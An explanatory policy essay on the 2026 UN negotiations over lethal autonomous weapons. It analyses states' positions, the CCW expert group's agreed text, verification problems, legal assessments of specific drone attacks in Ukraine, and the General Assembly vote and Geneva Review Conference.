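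The United States defends the word "appropriate" by arguing that one standard cannot fit every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than an attack drone circling over a city. That is sensible, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 version also replaced "shall" with "will", which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide.

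On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a hurried revision would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do about those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

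The Pentagon had still not published a new version of its 2023 directive in late September, according to a Washington Post report that Xinhua (2026) summarised. The Post also found that several of the directive's provisions resembled ones that American and Russian diplomats had just succeeded in removing from the UN text. No new version appears to have come out since, so it is unclear whether the United States will keep the standard it has offered as an alternative to a treaty.

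Other decisions point towards fewer limits. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected that restriction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion may be too strong, because the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI refers to existing policy on human control, though the Pentagon is now rewriting that policy.

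The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

All this weakens the American case for voluntary rules, because a president can order a new policy with a 90-day deadline. A treaty is much harder to change, which the United States considers a drawback because negotiators would be locking in rules for a technology that the Pentagon now thinks it has to reconsider every year.

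### Russia, Turkey, Israel and India

Russia agrees that a human must answer for every use of lethal force, but it holds that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself. It set out this view in a working paper of March 2024, which the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) summarises. Russia also holds that the CCW is the only suitable forum for the talks, which must balance humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests.

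Russia lists ways to keep an officer responsible without having anyone watch each attack. The officer can limit the types of target, the area, the time and the number of strikes, and can keep the ability to switch the weapon off. This list is close to the ICRC's. The main difference is that the ICRC wants to make such limits compulsory, whereas Russia would let each army choose among them.

Russia is also in no hurry. In March 2026 its delegate said it would "really not be a tragedy" if the expert group failed to agree on recommendations, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). JURIST reported that Russia raised procedural objections at the November conference and again cited its 2024 paper.

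Turkey's objections are more legalistic. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate stated for the record on the last day of the September session that the agreed elements create no new obligations and that their references to human control set no standard beyond existing law. Turkey interprets "must" in the text as referring only to obligations a state already has under the treaties it has joined. It also said the group's work should be neither a step towards a treaty nor the basis for one.

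In the same statement, the delegate said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industrial activity, or require states to share source code or training data. These conditions would protect Turkey's arms industry. Turkey is a major exporter of drones, including the Kargu-2 that UN experts reported in Libya.

Israel has emphasised the possible benefits of autonomous weapons, telling the expert group in 2018 that they could have humanitarian as well as military advantages, such as more precise attacks. It has also made one such weapon for decades, the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives onto the radar by itself. Israel has sold the Harpy to China, India and Turkey, among others, so these governments have a practical interest in what a treaty would cover.

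India chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, and in 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It considers a treaty premature while states disagree on how to define the weapons, and it wants to keep the discussions in the CCW. It has also warned that new controls should not widen the technology gap between states. India's objection is therefore mostly about timing and forum, so it could in principle support a treaty later without contradicting its arguments.

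### China's narrow ban

China supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In a 2022 working paper it proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and to regulate the rest. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these features:

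- it is lethal;
- it is fully autonomous, so that no human can intervene;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it evolves by itself in ways nobody controls.

The drones that Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine used near Chasiv Yar probably had the first four traits in China's definition. They were built to kill, they cut their radio link so nobody could intervene or call them back, and they attacked whatever they saw. But nothing in the reports suggests they kept learning in flight, so a ban based on that definition would not cover them. Any army could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch to its weapons.

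The other weapons would still need "appropriate" human involvement, which is as vague as the Pentagon's wording. China's condition about definitions has become harder to defend since states agreed on a working description in September, but states can still argue about scope for years.

Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to rivalry, military advantage and the wish to preserve their status. That is probably right about their motives, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

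### Whether existing law is enough

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, including those that did not exist when states wrote it. An army that sends drones into a village to attack anything that moves is already breaking the law. The United States argues that the law requires human judgement in applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Russia adds that commanders are responsible for their subordinates, and that states must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

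The argument from weapons reviews has a gap, because not all states are legally required to conduct them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls the reviews a legal obligation for "many" states. The United States, Turkey, Israel and India have never joined the protocol that requires them, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. China has joined but reveals very little about its reviews.

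Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects more broadly that international law governs human decisions, while many AI weapons are black boxes that react to countless stimuli. This objection is only partly convincing, because launching one is also a human decision, and existing law can hold a commander responsible for it.

Belgium's delegate gave a better reply in March, saying that commanders need a clear framework because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong, and that arms makers and software developers want guidance too. Existing law requires a commander to spare civilians as far as feasible, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search a road lined with farmhouses, or how many tests its software must pass first. Two competent military lawyers could disagree about both questions, and a treaty could settle them.

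The Geneva draft calls only for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which makes the American objection to a single fixed standard weaker. That objection would be strong against a treaty that required the same control over every weapon. The Lieber Institute's researchers also mention a fear that strict rules would force operators to steer everything by hand, but neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots asks for that.

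If a treaty repeated existing law, its opponents would lose little by signing it. Presumably they expect courts and other governments to read more into the new text, and Turkey's list of understandings seems designed to prevent this. They may be right, but then the treaty would do more than repeat existing law, and they would need to explain why the change would be bad.

### Precision

Russia argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can comply with the law better than people do, because they are more precise, combine data from several sensors, and do not get tired or frightened. The argument has some merit, since frightened soldiers do shoot civilians and pilots watching delayed video sometimes hit the wrong house.

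The best available figures are CSIS's estimates that final-stage guidance makes small drones much more likely to hit their targets. Fewer misses probably mean fewer stray explosions. But a person chose the target in these attacks, and none of the proposed bans would forbid them. The most important question for a treaty is whether drones that choose their own targets kill fewer civilians than piloted drones, and no army has published figures comparing the two.

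Supporters of a treaty often point to the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute. Total casualties were 120 percent higher than in 2024. This is weak evidence against autonomy, since pilots flew most of these drones. Some pilots deliberately hunted civilians, a practice called a "human safari", while watching them on a clear video feed carried by fibre-optic cable. These attacks show that a precise weapon doesn't protect civilians if its crew wants to kill them, and that human control is not enough by itself, which is a problem for both sides of the treaty debate.

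During the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender software reportedly marked tens of thousands of people as possible targets, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human approved every attack. But its reported error rate of 10 percent would mean that thousands of people were wrongly marked. *Human Responsibility Retained* concludes that even flexible human judgement can become a formality when software produces targets faster than people can check them. The paper's example is a warning about the American standard of "appropriate" judgement, and it would apply equally to a treaty that required only human approval.

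### Rivals who ignore the rules

The United States argues that fixed standards would hold back its forces against adversaries who face no such limits. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some senior American military leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and describes Russia as working on its V2U drone without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries have.

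The history of landmines partly supports this argument. About 160 states belong to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but Russia does not, and it has laid them across much of Ukraine. Ukraine had joined the ban but accepted American mines in 2024, and in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. These governments decided that it was too risky to give up a useful weapon while Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, was using it.

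But the ban achieved a lot without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Even the United States, which never joined, has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Stop Killer Robots (2026) draws a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons and wants the states that "still value international law" to write the rules even if others stay away.

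How much a state would lose by obeying a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. Ukraine would have to give up Terminator mode and drones that search by themselves for trucks or fuel tanks if it accepted the ICRC's proposals while Russia ignored them. That would be a real loss, but Ukraine would keep most of the weapons it relies on.

The same argument applies to the existing rules that protect civilians and prisoners. They too restrict armies that obey them more than armies that don't, but the United States still defends them. It could reply that the benefits of these rules outweigh their drawbacks and that those of a new treaty would not. That is a reasonable position, but the United States would then have to show what the treaty's drawbacks would be.

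### What an inspector could tell from a drone

CSIS argues that autonomy lies in the software rather than in the drone. It made this point to improve American policy, but the point also supports a serious objection to a treaty. If inspectors cannot see whether a weapon is autonomous, states cannot check whether their rivals are cheating.

An inspector could learn quite a lot by examining a drone, including the size of its explosive charge and its approximate range. If the drone has neither an antenna nor a cable, she would know that nobody can approve its target in flight or call off the attack. If its computer is too weak to recognise images, it cannot search for trucks with its camera. With a copy of the software, she could test which of thousands of pictures it marks as targets, or fly the drone over parked vehicles with the radio off to see whether it attacks one.

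An inspector examining a drone could not tell which software its crew will load next month. Many drones have both a radio and a powerful computer, and a single setting may determine whether the software waits for the pilot's approval. Sometimes the only safeguard is an order to the crew, which leaves no trace in the drone. The number of drones would also make inspection difficult, since Ukraine alone has around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

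Inspecting a drone may not even reveal whether a human chose its target. Software at a headquarters could pick the target from satellite pictures and send the coordinates to a simple drone that flies there. An inspector would find nothing suspicious on board. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to count such software itself as an autonomous weapon.

Few armies would hand over their code, since an enemy who obtained it could learn how to fool the drones. In its September statement, Turkey ruled out any duty to share it. So the opponents are right that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons the way inspectors count missiles.

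The bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines have no standing corps of inspectors either. States adopted the laser ban in 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing a laser designed to damage eyes. The ban covers weapons designed to blind people permanently but leaves laser range-finders legal, although some can also injure eyes. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. This precedent is encouraging but not very strong. Armies had little need for such lasers, and a doctor can recognise a laser burn in a victim's eye, whereas wounds from an autonomous drone look like those from other drones.

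Mines are a closer comparison. Most anti-personnel mines are easy to recognise and count, so members of the Mine Ban Treaty can report their stocks and destroy them in front of witnesses. The Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is harder to check. The treaty allows it if a soldier sets it off by hand and bans it if a tripwire does, and an inspector in a depot could not tell which way soldiers will use it. Members have accepted this uncertainty for more than 25 years. But a tripwire is visible when someone finds the mine, whereas the setting on a drone may be lost in the explosion.

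Verification is just as hard without a treaty. The United States cannot check whether Russia or China reviews its weapons honestly under existing law, or whether the states that endorsed the 2023 declaration keep their promises. The difficulty is therefore a poor argument for voluntary norms, but it does justify writing rules that investigators can check after an attack. A treaty could require each drone to record when it took off, where it searched and whether anyone approved the target, and require the army to keep a copy of the software it used. An army could still forge or withhold these records, but investigators would at least know what to ask for.

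## The text that 128 states agreed on 4 September 2026

Three days before Türk spoke, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted the agreed elements, a set of draft rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the talks' term for autonomous weapons. Russia, China and the United States all accepted the rules, which go well beyond the eleven principles of 2019. But the rules are not binding, mostly repeat existing law, and do not ban weapons that target people. The drone in Zaporizhzhia probably qualifies as an autonomous weapon under them, though a Russian lawyer could dispute that.

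### Adoption on a Friday night

The group finished its talks on the night of Friday 4 September, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). In den Bosch gave the same date when he presented the report a week later. On the Friday he had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline as if the day had not ended, so 4 September would be the official date even if they finished after midnight. But AFP reported in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed on the text on Saturday 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the result that day, in a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

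Saying that 128 states "agreed" also slightly overstates their support, since consensus only requires that nobody objects. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, In den Bosch told delegates that they did not have to endorse the wording as long as they could "live with it".

The group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. On 5 June 2026, In den Bosch issued a new draft, which was put into a draft report on 7 July. In den Bosch suggested further changes on 11 August and circulated a revised report on 3 September, with a day and a half of meetings left. UNODA (2026) lists the two draft reports under the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1 and the adopted one as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, is a good baseline because it predates the final year of bargaining.

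### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The characterisation is the working description of the weapons the rules apply to. An early version appears in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. It covered any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage a target" without further human involvement, where "engage" means attack. By December 2025 the characterisation also required the weapon to identify the target, and described it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the last week, In den Bosch replaced this phrase with components that "operate together", which he considered simpler. Either wording can cover a drone that receives its target from a computer elsewhere, as long as no human intervenes.

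Delegates then argued about whether a system's purpose should determine if the text covers it. China wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", and India also preferred a test based on design. In den Bosch replied with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely good at destroying tanks. According to the United Nations transcript, he said before the adoption that the group had considered such tests and not adopted them: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." China's wording could have excluded the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because it was apparently looking for gas tanks.

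The word "lethal" was more contentious. The United States and South Korea wanted the description to mention "lethal force", and Russia had earlier proposed "causing death to a person". Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would still count if it took off one of her limbs but did not kill her. In den Bosch answered that the weapon has to be capable of killing, but a separate clause covers it even when a particular attack only injures people or damages objects. So a drone with an explosive charge counts even if it only burns an empty tank.

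In the December draft, a weapon remained a LAWS even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. In 2026 the group kept this rule but added an exception, which is the most important change. A weapon falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

The ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets", which would require a person to pick out every target in the group. In den Bosch refused, because the word "group" would then add nothing. He instead recorded an understanding that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they only name a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack. Five trucks that a crew has seen parked in a yard would be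 a specific group, but "army trucks on this road" would be a category.

Ireland pointed out that the choice of a target can become outdated before the weapon attacks. For example, someone could select a truck full of ammunition, and a drone could wait beside the road for days and attack the truck when it is carrying refugees. In den Bosch proposed that the attackers should also have to determine the "moment of engagement". Singapore's delegate objected that nobody can do this even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes. Britain and Brazil suggested "circumstances" instead, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The understandings that In den Bosch recorded on the last day do not deal with timing.

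These understandings should carry some weight in later arguments about the text, although they are not rules. In den Bosch read them out in a formal session and invited comments. Only Turkey spoke, and it did not challenge either of them.

### Four weapons and the description

Final-stage guidance is the easiest case to classify, because the pilot has determined the specific target and the drone is therefore not a LAWS in that attack. This seems to hold even if its software could also have searched for a truck by itself, so the same drone can meet the description on one flight but not the next. It is unclear how much thought a pilot must give a target to "determine" it, which matters when pilots approve targets that the software has marked.

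The drone in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. If its target was the petrol station its operators had entered into it, people had determined the target and the drone was not a LAWS. If the target was a propane tank, the classification depends on what the operators knew. If they had seen the station's tanks on a satellite picture, they could say they had identified the tanks as a specific group.

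But Ukrainian experts say the code contained the types of object the drone was trained to attack. Those types form what In den Bosch calls a category, and the software was to select which object in it to hit. If the experts are right, the description covers the drone. This is the better reading, because the drone could have attacked any matching object it came across, including one its operators did not know about. However, this reading relies on code that no outsider has examined.

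The ten drones near Chasiv Yar fit the description if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, since people chose only the area. Ukraine could reply that the target was the Russian unit holding those positions, since In den Bosch's example of a specific group was a formation. But drones that attack everything they see are not limited to one unit, and would also have attacked a medic or a villager.

A ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself is probably covered too, because it can kill people and its defensive purpose does not matter under the capability test. Czechia had warned against this result and wanted to exclude missile defences and systems that protect vehicles. The December draft left room to exclude some types of weapon later, and according to Turkey's statement, the adopted description also does not prejudge future understandings. The description itself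 prohibits nothing, so it has little effect on navies for now.

The reverse is also true, as France's delegate noted. A weapon that falls outside the description still has to comply with humanitarian law.

### The prohibitions

The December draft prohibits the use of LAWS in three situations:

- when the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason;
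- when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances;
- when the attack is aimed at civilians or civilian objects.

In den Bosch mentioned no changes to these three rules when he went through his revisions on 3 September. All three repeat existing law. The rule about effects comes closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it refers back to existing law instead of setting its own standard. Under the draft, for example, an army may not use a drone that searches a road for military trucks where the army cannot foresee what else the drone might take for a truck. Most armies would say they already follow this rule.

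The December draft also contained a more ambitious paragraph, under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

In den Bosch deleted this paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" could weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers. Their disappointment is understandable, because the remaining prohibitions apply when an army uses a weapon, and by then a factory may have built and exported thousands.

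### Human judgement and control

The best-known phrase in the drafts is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December draft described this as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. ThePrint gave much the same explanation in March, after an interview with In den Bosch. In the text, human control is therefore only a means of complying with the law. If an army's software broke the law less often than its officers did, the army could argue that the context called for less control.

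The draft then lists measures, which are more useful than the phrase. For the drone that searches for trucks, they would roughly mean that someone in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the attack is legal, and that the crew limits the types of target, the area, the time and the number of strikes. The drone would not be allowed to change these limits significantly without a human, for instance by learning in flight to treat vans as trucks. The crew would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to destroy or disable itself. The crew would also keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

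The list specifies what to limit but not by how much, so a commander could limit duration to either an hour or a week. States had already accepted in 2023 that they should limit targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that part of his list was essentially the 2023 language with some clarification.

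This part of the text had been getting weaker. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. A year later, the wording was only that such control was "needed". By July 2026, the text also no longer included the restriction to military objects.

The phrase may also have changed. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch seems to describe the adopted requirement as "control and human judgement", and Turkey's delegate had used the same word order on the last day. Neither of them said "context-appropriate". If the adopted wording is the same, "human" now describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that software may do some of the controlling. States have based positions on weaker arguments, though this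 reading would be strained because the text's other measures assign responsibility to people.

### Legal review and testing

Under the December draft, states should review the legality of a new weapon before using it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. If a software update enabled the truck drone to recognise a new kind of vehicle, for example, the army would have to repeat the review. States should also test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its users, and reduce both bias in the data and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

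The wording on legal reviews became stronger, against the general trend. The December draft said that states "should" conduct them, but Turkey's statement indicates that the final paragraph uses "must". The change is smaller than it sounds because In den Bosch had adjusted the paragraph to allow for differences in national obligations, and Turkey put its narrow reading of "must" on record.

Campaigners had wanted a stronger text. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposed that the group delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of this part, so that the measures could become treaty obligations.

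In January, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported criticism that the December draft left out predictability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon did what it did). By September the text included both, and Mexico's delegate welcomed them in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Other delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms.

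In den Bosch kept the paragraph on 3 September but added explanations and softened its main demand. States would have to ensure only that a weapon's capabilities and effects "can be understood", rather than that people actually understand them, so an army could comply by providing a good manual even if nobody read it.

### Accountability

The part on accountability starts from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In the December version, states must hold individuals accountable and operate the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They must also prevent and punish violations, and have effective procedures for investigating and reporting incidents. They should also provide training, clear instructions and controls that people can understand.

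Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the principle in March but argued that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control. This is slightly overstated, since a court can convict a commander for releasing a weapon nobody could control. Obtaining evidence is the bigger problem, because the December draft does not require an army to keep a drone's flight records or a copy of its software.

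In den Bosch amended two of these paragraphs in the last week to reflect states' differing obligations. He cut one down to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This probably reassured governments that do not want outsiders to tell them how to investigate their own soldiers.

### Did the United States and Russia weaken it?

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quoted two diplomatic sources who said that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted a consensus, which is possible, because it could have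 blocked the text without lobbying anybody.

There is good evidence that some of the late changes made it into the text. Austria's delegate complained the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. He named no one, but The Washington Post later named American and Russian diplomats.

The paragraph numbers also suggest late deletions. In August the draft rules ran to at least paragraph 48. On 3 September In den Bosch removed one paragraph, and by the next evening Turkey referred to the report's recommendations, which follow the rules, as paragraph 46. At least two more paragraphs were therefore apparently removed in the last day and a half, unless In den Bosch merged them with others. Switzerland had called the text a minimum on 3 September and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the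 whole package. More deletions apparently followed, but no state, including Switzerland, blocked the result.

But the two governments did not cause all of the text's omissions. The text already had no ban on targeting people in December, and the restriction to military objects had been removed two months before the final session. China proposed the narrowest description of all, but it was not adopted. Turkey called the exception for targets chosen by people "dear to our heart", and Britain, Singapore and India also resisted the proposal on the moment of engagement. The requirement for legal reviews became firmer.

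Van Rooijen's charge is fair if it means that Washington and Moscow used the consensus rule to cut the text at the end, but the majority did not have a strong text before that week.

### Was the attack on the petrol station lawful?

If the investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, and if Russia had promised to follow the prohibitions in the December draft, the drone would probably not have been inherently illegal. An army could use the same software to look for tanks in an empty field, so the drone is not inherently indiscriminate.

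The rule about effects is more promising for a prosecutor. The operators sent half a dozen armed drones into a large city with no way to call them off, and one hit an apartment building. The prosecutor would still have to show that the operators could not anticipate and limit what the drones would do, which depends on test results that only Russia has.

The clearest breach would be of the rule against attacking civilian objects. A petrol station is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, contains this test and requires attackers to treat a normally civilian object as civilian when in doubt. A station where army trucks regularly refuel might qualify as a target, but nobody has published evidence that this one did.

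If the station was civilian, the attack was unlawful whether a person or a machine chose the tank, because the people who entered the station as the destination had already aimed at a civilian object. A pilot who steered into the same tank by hand would have broken the same rule. Autonomy does make the crash harder to investigate.

If the station was a military target, autonomy matters more. The operators then had to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and take feasible precautions in choosing their weapon and the time of the attack. They also had to call off the attack if it became clear that it would break the rules. The law allows weapons that nobody can recall, including most missiles, but whoever fires one has to make the whole assessment beforehand, which here meant allowing for customers at the pumps and people in the buildings along the route. It is hard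 to see how sending several drones with experimental software into a city could pass that test, unless the station was of great military value.

The measures on human control would have added to existing law, but only as recommendations. The December draft's restriction to military objects would have explicitly ruled out the attack on a civilian station, but it only repeated existing law on that point, unlike the ICRC's stricter rule.

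The Russian soldiers in the trench near Chasiv Yar were lawful targets, so the test with ten drones did not necessarily break any of the three prohibitions. It did break them if the crews could not limit the attack to people who were still fighting, and drones that kill everything they see do not spare the wounded. Ukraine might answer that the crews knew only active soldiers were there, but without a video feed they could hardly have known that this was still true when the drones attacked. The test was therefore probably unlawful if it happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, but a lawyer would have to argue this from general rules, which would be unnecessary if the text banned targeting people.

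### What the text leaves out and what it is worth

The text's largest omission is the ban on targeting people that the ICRC (2026) had asked for. It also has no rules on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons, because those rules were deleted.

The text also does not cover software that only recommends targets to a human. Australia's delegate said on 31 August that the group did not intend to cover it. The rules would therefore not apply to a system like Israel's Lavender.

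The agreed elements have no legal force. France and Portugal both reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Portugal added that the group was not developing new law either. The report's two recommendations, neither of which mentions negotiations, are that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and that it decide by consensus how the group should continue its work.

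Even so, the text could be useful. Governments can copy it into their military manuals, and Britain's delegate expected lawyers and technical experts to discuss it. Negotiators would no longer have to start by arguing about what an autonomous weapon is. Russia and the United States would also find it awkward to reject in a treaty what they had accepted in a report, though a government can make that easier by recording reservations, as Turkey did in a long list.

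A week after the adoption, Austria's delegate called the elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol and said another round of discussions would not settle the open questions. Russia's delegate welcomed the same report, asked for a new mandate to continue the discussions, and said there was no convincing argument for any new restrictions.

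## The General Assembly vote and the Geneva conference of November 2026

Austria and Russia had drawn opposite conclusions from the September report, and neither changed its position during the autumn. In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, for a resolution in favour of negotiations. The CCW's Review Conference, where a single objection can block a decision, met in Geneva in November and declined to open treaty negotiations. It gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument and left open whether that instrument will be binding.

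### The vote in New York

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, the October resolution called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

The General Assembly's First Committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and support has hardly changed. The first resolution received 164 votes. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Support rose again in 2026 to 163 votes, one fewer than in 2023. The group of states voting against has changed more. In 2024 it consisted only of Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and the United States voted in favour.

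The 2025 text was mild. Austria and 30 co-sponsors urged the CCW's parties to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". They encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not ask for another round of consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating. If the 2026 resolution calls for negotiations outright, a stronger text won more votes than in 2025. But the newspaper's one-line summary could almost describe the 2025 wording too.

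The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in early December, and the result rarely differs much from the committee's vote. In 2024, the Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). No Assembly vote on the 2026 text appears to have been reported by early December.

Neither vote is binding, so a government that voted yes in October could still order autonomous drones in November. Only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions, as Computer Weekly explains, and the United States and Russia can both veto them.

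At least 39 of the 163 states that voted in favour also have no say in Geneva, because they are outside the CCW. Four of the five opponents belong to the convention, so at most 124 of its 128 parties can have voted in favour.

### A week in Geneva

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with a video message from Guterres, who asked the delegates to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument" with clear prohibitions and restrictions. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had wanted much more in 2023, when he and the Red Cross asked states to finish a treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which makes the delay look shorter than it is. In den Bosch had told ThePrint in March that the deadline would realistically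 be missed.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers, who are the states outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners that attend without a vote. As a result, the parties adopted neither the agenda nor the rules of procedure. Russia had done much the same two years earlier. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm that year's rules of procedure only if the parties restricted what observers could do. The parties met informally instead.

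Under the consensus rule, a party that dislikes a proposal doesn't have to argue against it if it can use up the week on the agenda. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report on the blog Bot Mutiny. By contrast, they thought the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the report.

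The treatment of non-member states caused another dispute on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because several of them had been kept out of the negotiations. Egypt signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it.

Meanwhile the delegates had at least four ideas about what to do next:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.
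- Peru proposed two years of work towards a protocol.
- Britain, France and Germany proposed talks that would leave the legal status of the result open.
- The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

The American plan would have run until about 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed it and said that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty did take 15 months from the first conference to the final text, but the states in that process had already agreed that they wanted a ban.

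Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that diplomats were "very slow". On Wednesday Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons were already in use and that states were late in writing rules for them.

### Where Ukraine and China stood

The Guardian counted Ukraine, China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This second-hand account is the most specific public description of the Ukrainian and Chinese positions at the conference, though "willing" could describe very different degrees of support.

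The report fits what China has said for years. China could support a protocol in November and still insist on its own narrow definition of what to ban.

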